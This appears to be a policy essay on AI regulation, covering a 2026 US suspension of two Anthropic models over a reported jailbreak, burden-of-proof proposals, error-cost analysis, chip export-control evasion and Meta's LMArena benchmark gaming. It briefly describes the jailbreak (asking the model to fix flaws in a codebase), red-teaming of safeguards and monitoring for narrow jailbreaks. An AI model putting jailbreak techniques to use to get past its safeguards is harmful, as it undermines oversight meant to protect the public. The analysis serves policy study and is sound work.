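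The order did not mention American users, but they lost access too. ICT Business' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models* explains that Anthropic would have had to verify every user's nationality to comply, and had no means to do so at the time. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone and left its older models running. A rule about users' nationality was even harder to apply than one about a developer's, because an email address or a credit card doesn't establish citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told other AI companies to consider whether they needed their own controls to check users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

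The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, but says it received only verbal evidence. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which this uncovered a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It reported that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

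Before the release, the US government, AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic expected people to find narrow jailbreaks and relied on monitoring to catch anyone who used them.

This account comes from the company that lost access to its customers, and the government may have known something that it didn't share. Later evidence can also justify overruling an earlier test, since one successful attack can reveal a flaw that thousands of hours of testing missed. But if Anthropic described the technique correctly, the relevant question was whether Fable gave an attacker more help than models already on sale. To find out, evaluators would have to give the same code to several models and compare the results, since a demonstration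 on Fable alone provides no comparison.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Customers had been without the models for 18 days. The reversal suggests that either the danger was smaller than officials had feared or the company dealt with it during the review. Without a published finding, other developers cannot tell which is true, so they don't know what kind of jailbreak would get their own models suspended.

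### Who has to prove what

Both disputes would have gone differently if the law had settled who must prove that a model is dangerous or safe, and what happens while the evidence is unclear. The proposals Congress and the industry discussed in autumn 2026 would settle both questions in very different ways.

Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process "grounded in technical facts". In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

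The burden of proof would differ under ARI's emergency orders, the FDA-style approval that Geoffrey Hinton wants, and the ban that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar proposed. Prosecutors enforcing the ban would presumably have to prove only that a system met the ban's definition.

| Proposal | Who must prove what | Can people use the model in the meantime? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval like the FDA's | The developer must show that the model is safe enough | No |
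| ARI's emergency order | The government must show a court substantial evidence of severe harm | Not for the first 72 hours, and afterwards only if the court refuses to extend the order |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | The government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes |
| The Sanders and Casar ban | The government must show that the system meets the definition | No, if it does |

The burden of proof matters most when evaluators are unsure. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a new model would let novices carry out serious cyberattacks. An approval system would keep the model off the market because the developer could not show that it was safe. Under Anthropic's bill, the government would probably lose in court because a 30% chance of a dangerous ability falls well short of an imminent catastrophe. The result under ARI's plan is harder to predict, but a well-documented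 30% chance might be enough, because American courts generally treat "substantial evidence" as less than proof that something is more likely than not.

The word "imminent" creates a particular problem for open-weight models. A court might find no imminent catastrophe on the day of release, when nobody has yet misused the model. If someone adapts it for an attack six months later, the court cannot recall the copies. A bill could address this by requiring less proof of danger to block a release that nobody can reverse. A hosted model could stay available on weaker evidence of safety, since its provider can switch it off.

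It also matters who produces the evidence. If evaluators need no licence, a developer can hire whichever firm has the least demanding tests, and the government will have to contest a favourable report with its own small staff. Licensing would let officials exclude firms that repeatedly missed serious problems, though it wouldn't guarantee good work.

In November Amodei outlined a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside tests, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, even if nobody had found anything wrong. This would give evaluators two or three times as long as the 30 days in the government's voluntary scheme.

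A deadline for the government would have changed the June case most. Under ARI's plan, the directive would have lapsed at 5:21 p.m. on Monday, June 15, unless officials had asked a court to extend it. An independent laboratory would have had a weekend to run the same code through Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

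## What errors and evasion cost under each approach

Officials will misjudge some models whichever side bears the burden of proof. To choose between allowing unsuitable models and wrongly excluding suitable ones, they need some idea of how much harm each error does. American lawyers developed a way to compare such harms in antitrust, the law against monopolies and price-fixing.

### The error-cost formula

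Easterbrook (1984), in *The Limits of Antitrust*, argued that the legal system should minimize the sum of three costs: harmful business practices that escape condemnation, useful practices that courts condemn or deter, and the system itself. For AI models, the sum is

total cost = (misses × harm per miss) + (wrongful exclusions × benefit lost per exclusion) + cost of deciding.

More accurate assessment is worthwhile only if it costs less than the errors it prevents. Easterbrook wrote, "We do not hold three-week trials about parking tickets." An office could likewise spend more on testing a meeting-scheduling tool than its mistakes would ever cost.

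Antitrust courts use both category rules and individual assessment. They condemn some practices as a class, such as price-fixing between rivals, even though they know the class includes a few useful agreements. For most other practices, they examine the circumstances. Easterbrook had little faith in that examination. He thought twelve economists with all the data and unlimited computing time would still disagree about whether a practice helped consumers. He proposed a series of quicker questions, starting with whether the company has enough power over prices to hurt anybody. Only cases that got past all of them would receive a full inquiry. OMB's rules for high-impact AI similarly put a quick question about the use before a full examination of the tool.

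Easterbrook also showed that when harmful cases are rare, courts can condemn more harmless contracts than harmful ones. Suppose 5% of a certain kind of contract is harmful and courts judge 10% of contracts wrongly. Out of 1,000 contracts, they condemn 45 of the 50 harmful ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the contracts they condemn are harmless. Real courts may do worse, since appeals courts reversed 17.3% of civil antitrust cases in 1983. Testers of AI models face the same problem if nearly all the models are acceptable.

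Easterbrook thought that courts should allow a practice when in doubt, because a wrongly permitted monopoly's high prices eventually attract competitors, while a wrongly condemned practice may stay illegal for decades. *The Easterbrook Theorem* (2021) describes this preference as deeply embedded in antitrust law. Critics think it rests on bad estimates. According to *Taking the error out of 'error cost' analysis*, antitrust conservatives overstate how common and serious wrongful condemnations are and understate the problem of harmful practices that courts allow.

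For AI, the preference for misses makes sense only when the harm is reversible. An office that buys a poor summarizing tool will probably notice and replace it, but nobody can retrieve a personnel file once a foreign intelligence agency has it.

Easterbrook worried that mistaken prohibitions would last. A company accused of a forbidden practice usually denies doing it instead of explaining its benefits, so judges seldom hear a reason to lift the prohibition. The same worry applies to AI more generally, because agencies that can't use a class of models don't find out how well those models would have worked. Wrongly excluding a model therefore leaves little evidence, while wrongly approving one may be reported in the newspapers.

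### A worked example

Suppose 100 offices each want to use a different model, and 10 of the models are unacceptable. A category, such as models from one country, contains 20 of the 100, including 8 of the unacceptable ones. The category is a good proxy, because 40% of the models inside it are unacceptable, compared with 2.5% of those outside. A test catches 80% of unacceptable models and wrongly fails 10% of acceptable ones. The loss is 10 units for each unacceptable model allowed, 1 for each acceptable model excluded and 0.1 for each test.

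- If the government bans the category, it misses the 2 unacceptable models outside and wrongly excludes the 12 acceptable ones inside. The total is (2 × 10) + (12 × 1) = 32.
- If it tests every model, it misses 20% of the 10 unacceptable models, or 2, and wrongly fails 10% of the 90 acceptable ones, or 9. With 100 tests, the total is 20 + 9 + 10 = 39.
- If it tests only the category, it misses an average of 1.6 of the 8 unacceptable models inside and both of those outside, or 3.6. It wrongly fails 1.2 of the 12 acceptable models and pays for 20 tests. The total is 36 + 1.2 + 2 = 39.2.

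The ban is the cheapest of the three, but changing a single cost changes the ranking:

| Approach | Original costs | A wrongful exclusion costs 3 | A test costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the category | 32 | 56 | 32 |
| Test every model | 39 | 57 | 30 |
| Test only the category | 39.2 | 41.6 | 37.4 |

Tripling the cost of a wrongful exclusion adds 24 to the cost of the ban, which causes 12 of them, but only 2.4 to the cost of testing the category. If the other costs stay the same, testing the category costs less than banning it once a wrongful exclusion costs more than about 1.7, or a sixth of the cost of a miss.

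Testing every model misses as many unacceptable models as the ban does but wrongly excludes three fewer acceptable ones, so it is cheaper than the ban whenever 100 tests cost less than three wrongful exclusions.

A government could also ban the category and test the 80 models outside it. It would then miss only 0.4 models on average but wrongly exclude 19.8, for a total of 31.8, almost the same as the simple ban. If each test counts as 0.01, this option has the lowest total, 24.6, but if each wrongful exclusion counts as 3, it has the highest, 71.4. It therefore suits a government that is far more concerned about misses than about wrongful exclusions.

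The ban's result depends heavily on how well the category predicts which models are unacceptable. If the category contained only 4 of the 10 unacceptable models, the ban would miss 6 and wrongly exclude 16 acceptable ones, for a total of 76. The total for testing every model would still be 39, because the test doesn't use the category.

### Adding evasion

Developers can respond to a ban by leaving the category, for example by moving their headquarters or changing whatever feature defines it. Suppose half the acceptable models and half the unacceptable ones in the category get out. The ban now misses 6 unacceptable models instead of 2 and wrongly excludes 6 acceptable ones instead of 12, but its total still rises from 32 to 66.

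If the government tests every model, leaving the category doesn't help a developer, but learning to pass the test can. If the test then catches only half of the unacceptable models, testing everything misses 5 of them and its total rises from 39 to 69.

A rule that tests only the models in a category has both weaknesses, because a developer can evade it either by leaving the category or by getting an unacceptable model past the test. If half the models leave and the test catches only half of the unacceptable ones that remain, the rule misses 8 of the 10 and costs 81.6.

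Officials can fix a rule or a test, but fixes usually make it more expensive to apply. The best-documented example is the American effort to keep advanced AI chips from China, in which the rules have been evaded and fixed several times since 2022.

### Chips designed to fit under the limit

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that both exceeded a limit on computing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. By November Nvidia was selling Chinese customers the A800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The company said the chip met "the U.S. Government's clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed the limit, according to Euronews (2022).

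Nvidia was openly obeying the law, but BIS came to believe that such chips offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The speed of data exchange had been a proxy for a chip's usefulness in training large models, and Nvidia had reduced the speed much more than the usefulness.

In October 2023, BIS dropped the rule's data-exchange test and looked instead at a chip's total performance, its performance density (performance relative to the chip's size), and whether the maker had designed or marketed it for data centres. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* explains that density matters because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips to match a forbidden one. Exporters of certain chips just below the performance limit had to notify the government, which then had 25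 days to decide whether the sale needed a licence.

An engineer could have applied the 2022 rule using only a data sheet. The 2023 version also required a judgement about marketing and, for chips near the limit, a government review of individual sales. It covered many more chips, including powerful ones for video games. BIS reduced its misses and probably increased its wrongful exclusions, since most people buy gaming chips to play games.

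In January 2026 the US moved further towards individual decisions. It began to review licence applications for certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. Applicants must certify that US supply is sufficient, have a third party in the US test the chips, and check who their customers are and who can use the chips remotely.

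### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one in a foreign data centre. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains. That advice predated the demand for AI chips but remained in force for four years after the 2022 restrictions.

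On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). A Chinese laboratory could still rent chips from an unrelated company in Malaysia. A new rule took effect on November 19 to stop what BIS (2026) called circumvention through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

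Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies, or to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes what this requires them to work out:

- How much computing power those customers use. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to about 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips.
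- Whether several data centres count as one. The rule adds them together if they are "linked", meaning that they share resources and work as a unified whole.
- Where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters.
- Whether the use has changed. A data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer after buying its chips can come under the rule, even if it bought them second-hand.

Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. US-based companies are exempt if monthly reports are filed, and another exemption covers the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The US may also penalize countries that tolerate evasion.

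Each of these additions addresses a plausible way round a simpler rule, but the new limits can be evaded too. A laboratory that wants 2,000 H100s might rent 700 from each of three unconnected data centres. It couldn't easily train one large model across them without linking them, so the rule would make this evasion inconvenient but not impossible.

The repairs could have a large effect if officials enforce them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that American computing capacity will be 6 times what is available to Chinese companies in 2027. Strong controls on renting and smuggling and an end to licensed H200 sales would raise this to 12 times, which implies that Chinese companies would lose about half their computing power. The forecast for 2030 is much less certain, with the American lead under strict enforcement ranging from 5 to 17 times, depending on how many chips China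 makes itself.

Enforcement has been weak so far. US officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department reportedly paused its investigation and, according to Rhodium Group, put off restricting the company for months. The department acted on November 23, after a scandal made the case public. The more complicated rule won't reduce misses if the government doesn't pursue the violations it finds.

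Chinese laboratories seem to have relied on rented chips. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to anonymous sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai's next large model, GLM-5.5, could be delayed into 2027.

Besides using more computing power, a laboratory can improve its model by training it on a stronger model's answers. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes this as a growing practice that could undercut the chip controls. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded with their own safeguards, which partly explain the delay to GLM-5.5. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four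 times as large. Each time the US or its companies restrict one resource, the laboratories have a stronger reason to find a substitute.

### A special version for the test

Developers can also game tests, as Meta's release of the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick showed in April 2025. Meta advertised the model's high score on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That score, which ranked second, came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

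Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so it did not completely hide the difference. LMArena said Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from developers. Within days, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its rules.

A developer can also submit many versions and publicize the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the Llama 4 release. If 27 versions are equally good, but chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will typically be about 20 points above their true level. A buyer who sees only that score will overestimate the model even if the developer never trained it for the test.

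Evaluators can fix this too. For an open-weight model, they can compute a short code from the file they tested and compare it with the code for the published file, which takes minutes. For a hosted service, they can open an ordinary customer account and repeat some of the tests without telling the supplier. They can also limit the number of submissions or publish every result. Suppose these precautions double the cost of each test in the worked example to 0.2 but raise the share of unacceptable models it catches from 50% back to 80%. The total for testing everything falls from 69 to 49, so the precautions are well worthwhile, though it remains above the original 39.

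These cases suggest that evaluators can fix a test faster than officials can fix a category. LMArena responded to Meta in days, while BIS took a year to address chips like the A800 and four years to address rented ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to category rules, because LMArena could change its policy without drafting a regulation or consulting other countries. The A800's specifications were also public, so BIS knew what it had to address, whereas a company that trains its model on questions like the evaluator's may go undetected for much longer.

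### Estimates of the real costs

The worked example uses invented costs. Real figures exist for some of them, though few describe a government choosing between AI models.

#### What an office loses when it can't use a model

A higher price is the easiest loss to measure. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. A tax office that summarized 200,000 letters a year, each with 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, would pay $18,000 for o1 and about $660 for R1. The difference of roughly $17,300 is small for a tax office, but a department whose agents used a thousand times as many tokens would save about $17 million by using R1.

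This overstates what the office would lose under a ban. DeepSeek's prices were for its own servers in China, which the office should avoid anyway, and American companies that hosted R1 generally charged more. If a ban wrongly excludes a model, the office loses only the difference between that model and the best permitted one. That difference can change within months, as CAISI's price comparisons showed, but it still matters to some buyers. In July, Cooper (2026) reported in *CNBC: The US Wants To Restrict Corporate Use Of Chinese AI* that American companies were increasingly turning to Chinese models to cut costs.

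#### What replacement costs

No well-established figure exists for the cost of replacing a banned AI model across a government. The closest precedent with a detailed record is the programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from small American telephone networks. The Federal Communications Commission estimated the cost at $1.8 billion in 2020, but by 2022, after companies had applied for the money, the figure had risen to nearly $5 billion. Congress had provided only $1.9 billion and did not supply the rest until December 2024, so some carriers kept banned equipment in service while they waited.

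Replacing an AI model doesn't involve physical work on radio masts, so the amounts are a poor guide to what it would cost. But the early estimate was too low by almost two-thirds, partly because nobody knew exactly how much equipment was installed. Agencies that have to find DeepSeek models inside other companies' products have a similar problem.

#### What happens when staff use other tools

A ban can create misses as well as prevent them. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of people who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. If an office's approved tools are poor, some employees will paste documents into a personal account that nobody has examined. If this happens in 3 of the 12 offices that lose an acceptable model in the worked example, and does as much damage each time as a miss, the ban's total rises from 32 to 62.

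IBM's 2025 study of 600 organizations that had suffered data breaches found that one in five had a breach involving unapproved AI. Breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organizations with a lot of unapproved AI than at those with little or none. The tools may not have caused the whole difference, because organizations that tolerate them may be careless in other ways. IBM also sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. The study doesn't show how many employees used unapproved tools because of a ban. Estimating that would require surveying comparable offices before and after a ban.

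#### What a miss costs

The average breach in IBM's study cost $4.44 million, but breaches of government records can cost far more. In attacks discovered in 2015, hackers took records on about 22 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. In response, the government signed a $133 million contract for identity protection and later agreed to a $63 million settlement. Neither sum includes the records' value to a foreign intelligence service, which outsiders can't calculate.

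Wrong decisions can be just as expensive. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme accused hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients of owing money, based on an automated calculation that crudely averaged their income and used no AI model. A settlement in 2020 was worth about A$1.8 billion. The case shows a limit of bans based on origin, because the government's own method did the damage.

These are costs of disasters, and most unacceptable models will never cause one. In January 2025, for example, the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database of more than a million log entries, including users' chats, open to the internet. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it. There is no public estimate of the harm, and possibly nobody else copied the data.

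#### What a test costs

Researchers led by Princeton University reported in 2025 that they had spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine benchmarks for AI agents, or roughly $4,400 per model. That covers the computing but not the staff who built the tests. Dividing the annual budget of the UK's AI Security Institute by the number of models it tests in a year gives about £4.4 million per model, but the budget also pays for much other research, so the true cost of a test must be much lower. Even so, a search for catastrophic abilities could easily cost a hundred times as much as a standard set of benchmarks.

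#### Putting the figures together

Suppose that in the worked example each wrongful exclusion costs $17,300 a year, each test costs $4,400, and an unacceptable model does harm by causing a breach, which costs $4.44 million on average. The expected harm per miss then depends on how often such a model causes a breach. If the chance is below about 0.4% a year, admitting every model without a test is cheapest. Between 0.4% and 1.4%, testing only the category is cheapest. Above 1.4% the ban becomes cheaper, and above about 7% testing the models outside the category is worthwhile as well.

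The range from 0.4% to 1.4% is narrow, and there is no reliable estimate of the actual chance. Lists of AI incidents don't provide one because they include failures but not the offices that used the same models safely. US government agencies already report their uses of AI every year. If they also reported the breaches and serious errors that each use had caused, officials could start to estimate the chance for different kinds of tools.
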